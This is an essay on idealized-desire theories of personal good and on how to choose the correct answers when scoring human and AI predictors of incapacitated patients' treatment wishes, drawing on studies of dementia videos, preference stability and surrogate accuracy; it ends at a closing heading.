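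Sobel also rejects Enoch's claim that constitutive theorists should start from actual desires. If he would like butter pecan ice cream once he tried it, he says, then it already suits him, even though he doesn't desire it yet. People who arrive in a new town ask the locals where to eat, and it would be odd to refuse to ask because the desires they formed after hearing the answer wouldn't be their own. Railton wanted a person's good not to be alien to them, and we rarely feel alienated from what we would want if we knew more, though we can feel alienated from what we actually want, as a smoker may hate her craving for a cigarette.

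A critic could adopt Donald Hubin's more careful version of the actual-desire view, which gives authority only to a person's actual *intrinsic* desires, meaning what they want for its own sake. The gin drinker never wanted petrol for its own sake, so Hubin can explain the mistake without asking what an idealized drinker would want. Jurjako reports that Regan Reitsma has recently defended a similar view. On such a view, if the grieving widower wants the piano near him for its own sake, his wish has full authority now, and his answer three years later is at most evidence of what he wants today.

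Enoch refuses this help, saying that Hubin also favours some desires over others and, like idealizers, owes a reason for it. Sobel takes this to show that Enoch's starting point would give authority to every actual desire, including the smoker's craving. If so, it is a poor way to keep a person's good from being alien to them. Sobel's argument seems stronger than Enoch's, but it is less effective against Hubin, who can claim to handle many of the same cases with a simpler theory.

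### Which conditions does the forecast support?

Sobel's reason clearly supports requiring correct information. It also supports requiring Lewis's imaginative acquaintance, because someone can know every fact about pineapple and still have no idea how it tastes. So, other things equal, a proxy is better if the people who answered understood the options. This is true on the constitutive view too, and it gives the researchers a principled reason to correct the answers that relied on a wrong figure for storage.

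Requiring calm is harder to defend in this way. The grieving widower knows what the piano is, what it would sell for and what storage costs. If he also has a fair idea of how he would feel after selling it, his wish to keep it is a wish for the piano as it really is, and by Sobel's reasoning it has as much authority as his later wish to sell.

The ice-cream test has the same gap. The testers should keep the taster about equally hungry for each flavour, because otherwise the first has an advantage, but the need for accuracy doesn't settle how hungry she should be. She might prefer fudge when she is starving and lemon sorbet after dinner, and know exactly what each would be like on both occasions. The testers could choose the level of hunger at which she will actually be eating, and someone might similarly argue that the widower will be calm for most of the coming years. That is a good reason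 to tell him about those years, but it doesn't follow that he has to be calm when he decides. He could understand that he won't miss the piano in three years and still want to keep it, perhaps because he doesn't want to become someone who wouldn't miss it.

A supporter of calm could argue that grief distorts the forecast. A man in the first months of grief may be unable to imagine an ordinary evening without the piano, however often his daughter describes one. If so, his wish depends on a false picture, and waiting is one way to correct it. Researchers could test this by comparing what bereaved people expect to feel after a sale with what similar people actually feel. But the later man might forecast badly too. Sidgwick asked for an emotional forecast as well as an intellectual one, and after three years the widower may no longer have a vivid sense of what the piano meant to him.

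Such a test could even help rank the two predictors F and G. After the correction for storage costs, 18 of the hundred questions remain in dispute. Suppose on 8 of these, the person at three months changes to the three-year answer after learning accurately what life is like after such a sale. Suppose also F had matched the three-year answer on 7 of the 8 and G on 1.

| | Matches on the 90 agreed questions | Score on three-year proxy | Score on corrected three-month proxy |
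|---|---|---|---|
| F | 82 | 90 | 84 |
| G | 68 | 70 | 76 |

F now leads on both proxies, although 10 disputes remain and nobody has shown that the answers people give when calm should be authoritative. If the three-year answers had changed once people remembered more vividly what they were giving up, the correction would have favoured G. The decision to correct bad forecasts therefore doesn't determine the result. The researchers would have to make sure that the new information improved people's understanding and didn't merely push them towards an answer.

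Sobel's reason supports a long period of reflection, like calm, only while it improves the person's forecast. Once the forecast is accurate, more reflection may still change what the person wants, but Sobel's reason no longer explains why the later desire should count for more.

In a later essay, *How to be a Subjectivist* (2017), Sobel proposes a broader test. A subjectivist's conditions mustn't assume from the start that some things are worthier of desire than others. That requirement isn't enough, because someone could meet it by giving authority to what a person wants on Tuesdays, while wearing a hat, or on heroin. Sobel thinks such conditions are arbitrary because they do nothing to bring out the person's genuine concerns. He adds that people can be wrong about their own concerns, so a good procedure doesn't need everyone's approval.

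The Tuesday rule fails this test, but grief is much harder to judge. Supporters of the three-year answers may say that grief distorts a man's concerns much as heroin would, while supporters of the three-month answers may say that nothing reveals them better. Both sides can claim to be looking for his genuine concerns. Sobel doesn't let the man himself decide which concerns are genuine, so the two sides would need a further account of that, and they are likely to disagree about it too.

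If the idealized self is an adviser, as Railton's is, it can be calm and still give advice suited to someone who is not. Jurjako describes Michael Smith's example of a man who loses badly at squash and is so angry that he wants to hit his opponent with the racket. A fully rational version of him would walk over and shake hands, but would advise the actual man to leave the court politely, because he might lash out if he got that close. The widower's adviser might likewise be perfectly calm and still tell him to keep the piano for now, because losing it this year would hurt him badly.

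If researchers ask a man after three years whether he would sell the piano, they learn what he wants for himself at that point. To get something closer to advice, they would have to ask whether he wishes he had sold it at three months. He could answer yes to the first question and no to the second while being equally calm and well informed for both.

### Too many lives for one head

Sobel admits that his reason loses its force if the ideal conditions can't produce an accurate forecast. He was one of four philosophers, with David Velleman, Connie Rosati and Don Loeb, who argued between 1988 and 1995 that full information may not produce one. His example of the first kisses is part of that argument. Experiences can interfere with one another, so adding more of them can make the forecast worse.

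The problem extends beyond first experiences. Suppose the widower is comparing twenty quiet years at home with twenty years of travel. To know what the quiet life is like, he may have to be someone who has never wanted to leave. If he also remembers crossing Mongolia, he will experience evenings at home differently. If he instead lived one life, forgot it completely and then lived the other, he would have no memory of the first to compare with the second.

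This may not matter much for a question about one piano, because he doesn't need to hold every possible life in mind and has probably lived both with and without a piano. The difficulty grows with the size of the choice. It is most serious for theories based on what a person would want after appreciating everything their life could contain, and the verdicts of those theories are also the furthest from any proxy.

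Some subjectivists don't require anyone to appreciate two lives at once. Sobel describes a proposal, which he associates with Chris Heathwood and Eden Lin, to evaluate each life separately. We ask how strong the person's desires in that life are and how far they are satisfied, and then compare the totals. The desires still have to be accurately informed about their objects, so the proposal keeps what Sobel cares about most.

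If researchers adopted this proposal, however, they would have to predict how well the widower's desires would be satisfied over the years with the piano and without it, rather than his verdict on selling it. They would have the advantage of being able to observe one of these futures, but would have to estimate the other from people in similar positions. They would also need a way to compare the strength of a wish in one life with that of a different wish in another.

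### Enoch's rejoinder, colours and Dorsey

Enoch wasn't persuaded by Sobel. His rejoinder, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, returns to the fact that philosophers who explain normative facts by our responses rarely let all of our actual responses count. Sobel's theory favours desires that are truly for their objects, and a critic can ask why that should give a desire authority. If I really do want the marriage I imagine, the critic might ask, why should that desire count for nothing? Sobel's best answer is that it may count in favour of the marriage I imagine, but nobody is offering me that one. This seems a good answer when a desire rests on a mistake, but it doesn't apply to two desires that are both accurate, and those are the desires that make F and G differ.

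Jurjako develops the revisionary route that Enoch left open, using an analogy with colour. Some argue from the science of vision that colours don't belong to objects independently of us, though they seem to. On that account, to be green is to look green to ordinary perceivers in normal light. Someone who accepts this still has a reason to take a jumper to the shop window before deciding what colour it is. How it looks in daylight makes it the colour it is, and how it looks under the shop's yellow lamps may be a poor guide to that. So she can try to track a fact that depends on how the jumper would look to people like her, but not on her present impression.

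The analogy fits prediction well, because the daughter can try to track what her father would say under the right conditions even if his saying it is what makes the option good for him. Once those conditions are fixed, a constitutive theorist can therefore use Enoch's natural answer to explain why some predictors and proxies are better than others.

But the analogy doesn't explain why those conditions are the right ones. Daylight is a convenient standard for colours because people mostly see the same colours in it, and we would lose little by using a slightly different light. Bereavement has no comparable standard. People vary much more in what they want than in how grass looks to them, and if the daughter chooses the wrong standard, her father may lose the piano.

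Voin Milevski raised a circularity worry about Jurjako's theory that resembles the one about validation. If the correct judgements about reasons are just those that a rational person would endorse under ideal conditions, there may be no independent standard for separating correct judgements from incorrect ones. Jurjako replies that what reasons are is a separate question from how we find out which reasons we have, and that we can turn to the second once we have answered the first. He defends his answer to the first on the ground that it fits a scientific picture of the world better than independent values do. His reply is fair because, unlike researchers who train a model on three-year answers and cite its score as evidence for calm, he doesn't support his theory by counting how often people's judgements agree with it.

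His theory would still be hard to turn into a set of correct answers. On his account, a fact is a reason for someone to act if they would be disposed to act on it "in conditions where X is rational", where X is that person. He deliberately leaves the notion of rationality open. In a companion piece, *Précis of the Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View* (Jurjako, 2026), he also leaves open whose conception of a rational person is decisive, and expects people to work this out through reasoning and negotiation. That may be a sensible view of how reasons develop in a society, but researchers couldn't use it to choose between the two sets of answers, because it doesn't settle whether a man three months into his grief counts as rational.

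Dale Dorsey, a philosopher at the University of Kansas, argued in a talk that critics and defenders of idealization both overlook how different its roles in a subjectivist theory can be. He agrees with Sobel that subjectivism requires some idealizing of our favourable attitudes, but denies that it requires the kind most subjectivists have in mind.

It also matters which attitude a theorist idealizes. Sobel relies on liking and wanting, because he doubts that a thing could be good for us just because we believe it is. He cites Dorsey's earlier "Subjectivism Without Desire" for the opposing view. The two attitudes can easily differ. At three months, the widower might believe that selling the piano would be best for him and still not want to sell it. Two researchers who spoke to him on the same day would then record different answers if one asked what he wanted and the other asked what would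 be good for him.

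## How information, time and emotional state change the verdict

The widower is invented, but researchers have measured how much real answers depend on the conditions in which people give them. Much of this work concerns medical treatment near the end of life. Patients often can't speak for themselves when a decision is needed, so doctors encourage people to say beforehand what they would want, which is called advance care planning. Someone might do this on an ordinary day at a clinic, about an illness they have never seen, and face the decision years later, in pain or confused. Anyone who needs correct answers for scoring a predictor could use what the person said at the clinic, explain more before asking, ask again six weeks later, or ask people who already have the illness. The choice of method can change the answer for a large share of patients.

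### Two minutes of video

Volandes, Paasche-Orlow and colleagues (2009), in *Video decision support tool for advance care planning in dementia*, asked 200 people aged 65 or over, at four clinics in the Boston area, what care they would want if they developed advanced dementia. The options were life-prolonging care, which included resuscitation and a ventilator; limited care, which included hospital admission and antibiotics but not resuscitation; and comfort care, which aimed only to relieve symptoms. An interviewer read everyone the same description of the disease, and 94 of them, chosen at random, then watched a two-minute video of a woman who has it. The video shows her not responding when people try to talk to her, being pushed in a wheelchair and being fed pureed food.

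| | Description only (106 people) | Description and video (94 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort care | 64% | 86% |
| Limited care | 19% | 9% |
| Life-prolonging care | 14% | 4% |
| Uncertain | 3% | 1% |
| Gave a different answer six weeks later | 29% of the 94 reached | 6% of the 84 reached |

The gap in comfort care is 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11 to 34). Because assignment was random, the video is the most likely explanation for most of it. But the two groups differed somewhat at the start, and the interviewers knew who had seen the video. Volandes filmed and edited it, was one of the two interviewers, and made the follow-up calls.

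A predictor that answered "comfort care" for everybody would score 64% against the first group's answers and 86% against the second's. The 22-point gain would come entirely from the change of proxy, since the predictor uses no information about individuals.

Researchers who treated the second group's answers as correct would give authority to a *briefed* verdict, one people give after learning what the option involves. Sobel's argument from accurate forecasts supports this if the video improved people's forecasts, and there is some evidence that it did. The video group averaged 4.5 out of 5 on a knowledge test afterwards, against 3.8 for the others. But the five questions were about whether the disease is curable and whether patients can communicate, recognize their family, walk and feed themselves. None was about how patients feel, so someone could get full marks and still be badly wrong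 about whether such a life is miserable.

The scenes in the video show the same losses. Volandes and colleagues acknowledge that a video can favour a particular perspective and that they showed only one patient. If the woman enjoyed music, a film of her listening to it would have been just as truthful and might have shifted some answers in the opposite direction.

The effect also appears in people who have the disease, not just in those asked to imagine it. *Association of Communication Interventions to Discuss Code Status With Patient Decisions*, a systematic review, includes a 2016 trial by El-Jawahri and colleagues with 246 hospital patients who had advanced heart failure. Half heard a description of the possible goals of care. The other half also saw a six-minute video and received a planning checklist. Of the patients given the video and checklist, 68% preferred to forgo resuscitation,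 compared with 35% of those who heard only the description, though the trial can't separate the effect of the video from that of the checklist.

The form of a briefing may matter as well as its content. *Heterogeneity and changes in preferences for dying at home* (Gomes, Calanzani and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which 183 members of Dutch choirs and music associations read or watched stories relevant to choosing where to die. Afterwards they were more negative about dying at home and more positive about a hospice. Those who watched the stories on video also became more positive about nursing homes. So researchers who agree that a verdict should be well informed still have to choose the briefing, and two honest briefings could produce different correct answers.

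### Asking again

Another way to get a better answer might be to wait and see whether the first one lasts. In *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences*, Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues (2014) found 24 studies from which they could calculate the share of people or preferences that stayed the same. That share was above 70% in 17 of them. Seriously ill patients generally had more stable preferences than older people without a serious illness, and preferences to refuse a treatment were generally more stable than preferences to have it. The reviewers could not combine the results into a single estimate because the studies' methods differed too much.

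A newer review, *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025), covers 25 later studies with 5,711 patients. In 10 of the studies, at least half the patients changed their goals or preferences. The reviewers think this challenges the earlier conclusion that preferences are stable.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from different ways of counting changes. Murali and colleagues counted a patient as unstable after any change during the study, and some studies asked patients as many as seven times. Among the 15 better studies, the share of patients who changed was about 7 percentage points higher for each additional round of questions. We should expect this pattern even if preferences are no less stable in the studies with more rounds. If patients have a one in five chance of departing from their previous answer at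 each new interview, 20% will have changed at least once after two interviews, and about 59% (1 − 0.8⁴) after five. Some of those changes could be slips or passing moods. It seems safe to say that many seriously ill patients will give a different answer at some point, but less safe to say that the typical answer lasts only a short time.

Some changes in preference also raise no question about which answer to believe. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, a study of frail older people, describes a man in his early nineties who thought it extremely important to support those close to him. His wife had dementia and lived in a care home. After she died, he rated supporting others as less important, presumably because he no longer had her to support. His earlier answer was not a mistake, but a predictor that gave it at the later interview would be out of date.

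Other changes are harder to interpret, because by the time of a later interview the patient may be sicker, be in a different mood and have a different idea of the prognosis. In three of the studies that Murali and colleagues reviewed, patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to change their preferences, and in one of these they moved towards more aggressive care. In another, patients who felt hopeless tended to move towards quality of life and away from living longer. Patients may therefore be less well informed, or more despairing, when they give the later answer than when they gave the earlier one.

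The latest recorded answer can also depend on who keeps the record. In *Charting the future*, a study of the medical charts of people with Parkinson's disease and similar conditions, nursing homes recorded a preference against hospital admission for 53% of patients a year before death and 87% in the last six weeks. Hospitals recorded this preference for only 3 to 5% at either time. Some of the rise in nursing homes came from staff completing entries that had been blank. Researchers who took the last chart entry as the correct answer would get very different results from nursing homes and hospitals.

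### Stable or merely settled?

In the dementia trial, people who saw the video kept to their answers much more often than those who didn't. The video group also scored higher on a statistic that allows for chance agreement, 0.79 against 0.35, so the difference was not just because most of them had chosen the same thing. Volandes and colleagues think this stability suggests "a more accurate reflection of patients' values and wishes".

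That may be so. People who haven't understood a question may answer it almost at random, so better understanding should make their answers somewhat more stable. But pictures are also easier to remember than a paragraph read aloud. People may have given the same answer six weeks later because they still remembered the same woman, and they would have been just as consistent if she had been a misleading example.

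Stability matters in practice because a hospital can't easily follow a wish that changes every few days. It is harder to see why stability alone should give a wish authority. Someone who wrongly believes that resuscitation nearly always works can go on asking for it for years. A rule that only stable answers count could also have two effects that few people would defend on principle. If preferences to refuse treatment are generally more stable, it would discard more requests for treatment than refusals. It would also discard fewer answers from educated people, whose preferences Auriemma and colleagues found to be more stable.

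Stable answers are also easier to predict. A predictor that simply repeated each person's first answer would match 71% of the six-week answers among people who only heard the description, and 94% among those who also saw the video. If researchers dropped everyone who changed their mind, its score would rise to 100% even though the predictor hadn't improved.

### The will to live from one day to the next

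Feelings can change much faster than a six-week interval can reveal. In a 1999 study in *The Lancet*, Harvey Chochinov and colleagues repeatedly asked dying cancer patients to mark the strength of their will to live on a 100-millimetre line. Relias Media's *Will to Live in the Terminally Ill* reports that 585 patients entered the palliative care unit in Winnipeg and 168 of them were clear-headed and strong enough to take part, so the results leave out the sickest patients.

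The typical patient seemed steady, with a median change of less than 10 millimetres over every interval. But the largest changes were considerable, averaging 33.1 millimetres over 12 hours, 48.8 over a week and 68.0 over 30 days. The median can stay small while individuals change a lot, because some improve while others get worse. The largest change also tends to grow with the number of readings, just as more interviews find more people changing their minds, but a change of a third of the scale within 12 hours is still large.

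*Will to live in the terminally ill* reports that anxiety and depression were the main predictors of the will to live early in a patient's stay, and that breathlessness replaced them as death approached. According to *Clinical briefs*, Chochinov and colleagues concluded that requests to die are often transient, and that doctors considering them should look for a sustained wish to die.

This is good advice even if the sustained wish isn't the truer one. Death is irreversible, so doctors have reason to be cautious whichever verdict has authority. If a patient asks to die on Monday but would want to live on Tuesday, a doctor who acts on Monday does something terrible, while waiting would lose only a day. The same reasoning wouldn't justify ignoring a request for morphine until it had lasted a week.

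### Why neither state predicts the other well

George Loewenstein, an economist and psychologist, has long argued that calm people are bad at working out how they would feel in distress and taking it into account. He calls this problem a hot-cold empathy gap. Calm people underestimate how much pain, fear or craving will change what they want, and people who are in pain, afraid or craving something overestimate how long their present wishes will last.

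Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, give a simple model of this. Let *u*(*c*, *s*) be what a person gets from some outcome *c* when in state *s*. A person now in state *s′* who tries to predict this arrives at

(1 − *α*) *u*(*c*, *s*) + *α* *u*(*c*, *s′*),

where *α* lies between 0 and 1. If *α* is 0, the prediction is correct. If *α* is 1, the person expects to feel exactly as they do now. In between, they know which way their tastes will change but underestimate how far.

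In an experiment they cite, office workers chose a snack to receive a week later. Among those who were hungry when choosing and expected to be hungry on delivery, 78% picked an unhealthy snack, compared with 26% of those who had just eaten and expected to have just eaten on delivery. The figure was 42% for hungry workers choosing for a time when they would be full, and 56% for full workers choosing for a time when they would be hungry. Both of these last two groups adjusted for their future hunger, but not enough. As a rough illustration, treating the percentages as the utilities in the formula gives an *α* of about 0.3 for the hungry workers and 0.4 for the full ones.

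Illness shows a similar pattern. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a study in which people who were not patients rated life on long-term dialysis at 0.39, on a scale from 0 (as bad as death) to 1 (perfect health), while dialysis patients rated their own lives at 0.56. In another study, people waiting for a kidney transplant predicted their quality of life a year later with and without one. Those who got a kidney were less happy with their lives than they had predicted, and those who didn't were happier.

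Much of the gap between the patients' 0.56 and other people's 0.39 looks like a mistake in forecasting. When researchers got people who were not patients to think harder about how humans adapt, their estimates moved towards the patients' own. The gap grew when researchers made the scale more precise, which suggests that patients were not simply using the scale differently.

### The calm verdict and the patient's verdict

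Supporters of the calm verdict have a fair case. People in great distress tend to expect it to last, but it often doesn't. Doctors can treat depression or breathlessness, and it seems right to try that before accepting someone's judgment that life has become worthless. A calm person may be better able to consider both today's pain and a daughter's wedding next month.

One woman in *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* wanted to stay out of hospital throughout the study, but said that on an earlier occasion she had been in so much pain that she thought "Do what you like". She may have changed her mind about hospital, or she may have been too exhausted to go on deciding, so it isn't obvious that this was a verdict.

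But distress isn't always a temporary distortion. If a patient will be breathless until he dies, the answer he would give while breathing easily is about a life he no longer has. Other feelings may contain a judgement. The Hospitalist's *Sense of Dignity Drives Will to Live Among Terminally Ill Patients* reports a later study of 189 patients with end-stage cancer, in which the will to live was related to patients' sense of dignity and to whether they felt they were a burden. A dying man who thinks he is a burden may be wrong about how his wife sees it, and someone should tell him so, but he may also be right that she is worn out. If researchers counted only what he said once the feeling had passed, they might discard something he knows about his marriage.

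Being ill is also different from being distressed, and the case for listening to patients doesn't depend on their being upset. The dialysis patients may have been calm when they rated their lives, and unlike everyone else, they knew what those lives were like. A patient also has to live with or without the treatment, and it seems odd to let a healthier self who has to do neither decide.

Patients often choose differently from people who don't have their disease. *Therapy Preferences in Melanoma Treatment* compared people with the cancer, healthy people and health care providers on a choice between 16 weeks of life with moderate side effects and 8 weeks with mild ones. Among the patients, 44% preferred the longer life, compared with 26% of the healthy people and 17% of the providers. This makes it hard to say what a fully informed person would choose, because the patients and providers differed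 most and both had relevant knowledge. The providers presumably knew most about the treatments and had watched many people go through them, while the patients knew what it was like to have the disease.

The patients may still have been wrong. Patients who had already given up on treatment may have been less likely to be in the study. Some patients may accept almost anything because they are frightened of dying, and others may rate a hard life highly because they have stopped hoping for a better one. Experience also doesn't always make people more willing to be treated. In *Relevant Study*, 70% of patients with advanced pancreatic cancer at first said they would accept heavy side effects from chemotherapy for twice the survival time, but later only 43% did. They may have learned what the side effects were like, or been worn down by them. If it was some of both, it is hard to say which answer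 a predictor should match.

Researchers can't ask people with advanced dementia who can no longer communicate what the illness is like or which treatment they want, so every verdict in the dementia trial came from someone who didn't have the condition. Some patients may also have no single verdict to report. In *Exploring the underlying structural mechanisms and whole-person perspectives*, participants described terminal cancer patients who wanted to die sooner and wanted to live at the same time.

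### What four proxies assume

These studies show that people's verdicts differ with the conditions, but not which verdict is right. A knowledge test can show that one group understood dementia better, and a follow-up can show that someone predicted their own feelings badly. Researchers would have to add assumptions like those below to conclude from either finding which verdict is right.

| Proxy | What researchers would record | What it assumes |
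|---|---|---|
| Briefed verdict | The answer people give after a description or a video | The briefing gives a fair picture, and understanding the option is what gives an answer authority |
| Repeated verdict | The answer people give on several occasions | A lasting wish counts for more than a passing one, and it hasn't lasted only through habit or an uncorrected mistake |
| Calm verdict | The answer people give when they are not in severe pain or distress | Strong feeling distorts judgement, and calm people can imagine distress well enough to decide about it |
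| Verdict after the event | The answer people give once they have lived with the illness or the treatment | Experience teaches people about the option and doesn't merely change what they want, and survivors can speak for those who died |

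## What counts as a correct answer when AI predictions are scored

To score an AI predictor, researchers need an *answer key*, the list of verdicts they will treat as correct. They could use verdicts that people give after a briefing, repeatedly, or while calm, or the verdicts of people who have lived through the event. Studies of predictors for incapacitated patients mostly use something simpler, the answers people give when asked to imagine being ill. This practice is older than AI, and researchers first used it to test how well relatives predict patients' wishes.

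### Relatives and imagined comas

When a patient is unconscious or too confused to decide, a surrogate, usually a relative, decides for them. Under the standard of *substituted judgment*, the surrogate should make the decision the patient would have made. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, point out that the best test would compare surrogates' decisions with what patients want while incapacitated, which nobody can find out. Researchers therefore ask patients who can still answer what they would want in various scenarios, and separately ask their surrogates to predict the answers. In one scenario, patients imagine that they have been in a coma for months after a stroke and can't breathe without a machine. They then say whether they would have told the doctor to try to revive them if their heart stopped.

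Across 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the surrogates answered correctly about 68% of the time. Researchers still compare new predictors with this figure. It measures how well relatives predict what a competent person says about an imagined coma. Their accuracy may differ at a real bedside, and Shalowitz and colleagues suspect it is lower there because relatives have to follow the medical facts while stressed and grieving.

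The score also depends on which questions the researchers ask. Shalowitz and colleagues wrote a simple rule that uses no information about the individual patient. It predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and will otherwise refuse it. On the scenarios where they could test it, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%. Shalowitz and colleagues think the surrogates did ten points better than usual because these scenarios were easier, with familiar conditions and treatments such as coma and resuscitation. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review, gives a median agreement of 71% between patients and surrogates, but in one 1997 study it covers, accuracy ranged from 17% to 97% depending on the scenario. Choosing easier scenarios could therefore raise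 a predictor's score by many points without improving the predictor.

### What a survey of older people records

*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier proposal by co-authors Annette Rid and David Wendler for a statistical model that would predict a patient's wishes from surveys of people with similar demographic characteristics. Critics objected that this would fail to respect the patient as an individual, however accurate it was. Earp and colleagues responded by proposing a personalized version, a language model trained further on material by or about the patient. They had not finished building and testing one when they wrote the paper.

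Starke and Jox, two critics of the personalized version, have built a predictor with colleagues using other machine-learning methods. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports a mean accuracy of up to 70.6%, using data from 1,811 Swiss participants in the Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe. They consider this as good as or better than typical estimates of human surrogates' accuracy.

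*Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences* (Meier, Vilpert and colleagues, 2023) analysed answers to the same survey from 1,469 people aged 58 or over in Switzerland in 2019 and 2020. Of these, 65.2% said they would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped. The questionnaire also asked how likely a 70-year-old is to leave hospital alive after being resuscitated outside a hospital. The true figure is below 8%, but only 9.3% of people chose the correct range, 0 to 25%. Those who did were 18 percentage points more likely to refuse resuscitation, after adjustment for age, education, health and other characteristics.

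A predictor that always answered "resuscitate" would match 65% of these answers. Starke and Jox's data were not necessarily the same, so we can't just subtract 65% from 70.6%. But any score near 70% should be compared with the share of people who gave the most common answer.

The wrong beliefs about survival matter more. If learning the true odds moved everyone else by the same 18 points, the share wanting resuscitation would fall from 65% to about 49%, so at least 16 people in every hundred would change their answer. If exactly 16 did, a predictor that matched 70 of the original answers would match between 54 and 86 of the informed ones. This is only an illustration, because people who already disliked the idea of resuscitation may have been more likely to read about it. But Meier and colleagues cite earlier studies in which most patients declined resuscitation after being told the odds.

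They also acknowledge that the questionnaire didn't offer an alternative such as comfort care, so some people may have thought that refusing meant being abandoned. A model trained on these answers will reproduce the effects of a bad estimate and an incomplete question, and will score higher for doing so.

### Language models and their answer keys

Cheng, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, gave GPT-4, a general-purpose language model, sample treatment choices and asked it to predict others. It was right about 70% of the time in two experiments. In a third, its accuracy rose from 53% with five sample questions to 64% with ten, then levelled off. Cheng describes the accuracy as comparable to that of surrogates.

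In a related project, *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, Gonzalez, Reed and Ozdemir tested GPT-4 on 50 synthetic cancer patients, whose answers they derived from real patients' choices. Each synthetic patient answered 48 questions about pairs of treatments that differed in survival, side effects on health, and cost. If a formula generates these answers, a high score shows that the model has worked out the formula. Real patients can also misread a question or think of something new partway through, and the formula leaves this out. In *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues note that the earlier scores of about 70% came from data in which patients' preferences were much alike, and that it was unclear whether models could predict individuals who differ.

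*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025) describes a GPT-4o-based agent that made suggestions about resuscitation. Participants told it about their preferences, then worked through five scenarios, including a treatable infection, incurable cancer and being confined to bed after chemotherapy. In each scenario, they made their own choice before seeing the agent's. Asia Research News' *Speaking for patients who cannot speak for themselves* reports that they agreed with the agent in 86.7% of decisions, and disagreed over guilt towards family, the cost of treatment and the real odds of recovery.

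| Predictor | Answer key | Conditions built into the key | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogates, in the studies that Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed | Patients' answers to hypothetical scenarios | Competent, imagining the illness | 68% |
| Shalowitz and colleagues' rule | The same, on a selection of easier scenarios | The same | 78.5% |
| Starke and Jox's machine-learning model | Older Swiss people's survey answers | At home or in an interview, usually with no briefing | Up to 70.6% |
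| GPT-4, tested by Cheng | Treatment choices the model had not seen | Options described by a few stated features | About 70% |
| The GPT-4o agent | Participants' own choices about resuscitation | Imagining the illness, after stating their preferences to the agent | 86.7% |

Ranking the predictors by the last column would be a mistake. The agent had an advantage because participants told it what they cared about and could correct it between scenarios, which a comatose patient cannot do. A curable infection is also an easy case, since most people would presumably want to be revived.

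### Four obstacles to checking a patient's last wish

Earp and colleagues accept that their own predictor would be hard to validate, and say the same of every other method. They give four reasons, which an invented case can illustrate. A retired teacher has a stroke, and her doctors have to decide whether to put her on a ventilator. She may have left no record of her views on ventilators, and she can't tell the doctors now. If they withhold the treatment and she dies, she can never confirm that they were right. If they treat her and she recovers, what she says then may differ from what she would have said before the stroke. Earp and colleagues add that an illness may sometimes change someone so much that we can't be sure she is the same person.

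If more people wrote down their wishes in detail, fewer patients would arrive without a record. But a better record wouldn't settle the case of the recovered teacher. She has a view about the ventilator now, and the researchers still need to decide whether to count it. She may know much more about ventilators than she did in the spring. She may also be so glad to be alive that she can't take her old objections seriously.

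Earp and colleagues conclude that the difficulty comes from incapacity and would remain under any standard or with any decision-maker, including a relative. They propose giving competent people carefully described scenarios and testing whether relatives, a personalized model or some other method best predicts their answers. Where possible, they would also study people who are close to losing capacity. They would compare predictions made from earlier data with what these patients say shortly before losing capacity and, where relevant, after recovering it.

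This is a sensible plan. Hospitals rely on relatives' predictions every day, though these can't be validated perfectly either, so imperfect validation alone is not a good reason to reject AI predictors. If a model does much better than relatives across many kinds of scenario, and also does better with patients who are about to lose capacity, it would be stubborn to dismiss the result entirely.

The comparison may not be neutral. A model trained on survey answers has learned how people respond to surveys, so a test that uses more survey answers favours it. The teacher's husband may have learned more from watching her refuse to visit her own mother in intensive care. He might predict her questionnaire answers badly and still know what she would say if the doctor were standing in front of her. But he would take the researchers' test calmly, at a table, and make the real decision after two nights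 without sleep. The calm setting favours him, and it is hard to guess whether that advantage is larger than the model's.

Patients who are about to lose capacity provide the better evidence, because their stated wishes are very close to the verdict researchers are trying to predict. If a woman with a worsening brain disease states a wish on Tuesday and loses capacity on Thursday, the bridge premise is only that her wish would not have changed in those two days. That can still be false, since some dying patients' will to live changes a great deal within twelve hours. Researchers would also get few such answers from people who lose capacity suddenly, in a car crash or from a stroke.

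### The wish she had and the decision she would make

Earp and colleagues want to know what the patient preferred when she was last autonomous, meaning able to decide for herself, rather than what she would want with full information or perfect calm. This target is more modest than Railton's or Lewis's. It might seem to avoid disputes about the right conditions, since she actually had these preferences.

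It avoids many of them, but not all. Earp and colleagues describe substituted judgment both as deciding as the patient would decide if she had capacity, and as following the preferences she had when she last had it. These can give different answers. Suppose the teacher told a survey interviewer in March that she would want to be resuscitated, believing that most people survive it, and that this was her last autonomous preference. If she regained capacity for an hour, a competent doctor would tell her that fewer than 8% of people her age survive resuscitation outside hospital, and would explain how her own chances differed. She might then refuse.

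A predictor that answers "resuscitate" is right about the preference she held in March, but one that answers "don't resuscitate" may be right about the decision she would make. An answer key made from the March survey would mark the first answer correct, even though ordinary medical practice, in which doctors explain before they ask, favours the second. The researchers only have to decide whether the imagined conversation includes a doctor, which involves no appeal to an ideal observer or a superhuman adviser.

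Researchers could say whether they are predicting what patients actually want or what patients would want if briefed on the odds, and score the second kind of prediction against the answers of people who have been briefed. The score would then support a claim about what people say after hearing the odds. That would leave open whether a doctor who can't brief a patient should follow the wish she actually had or the one she would probably have formed.

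### Scoring a system on later approval

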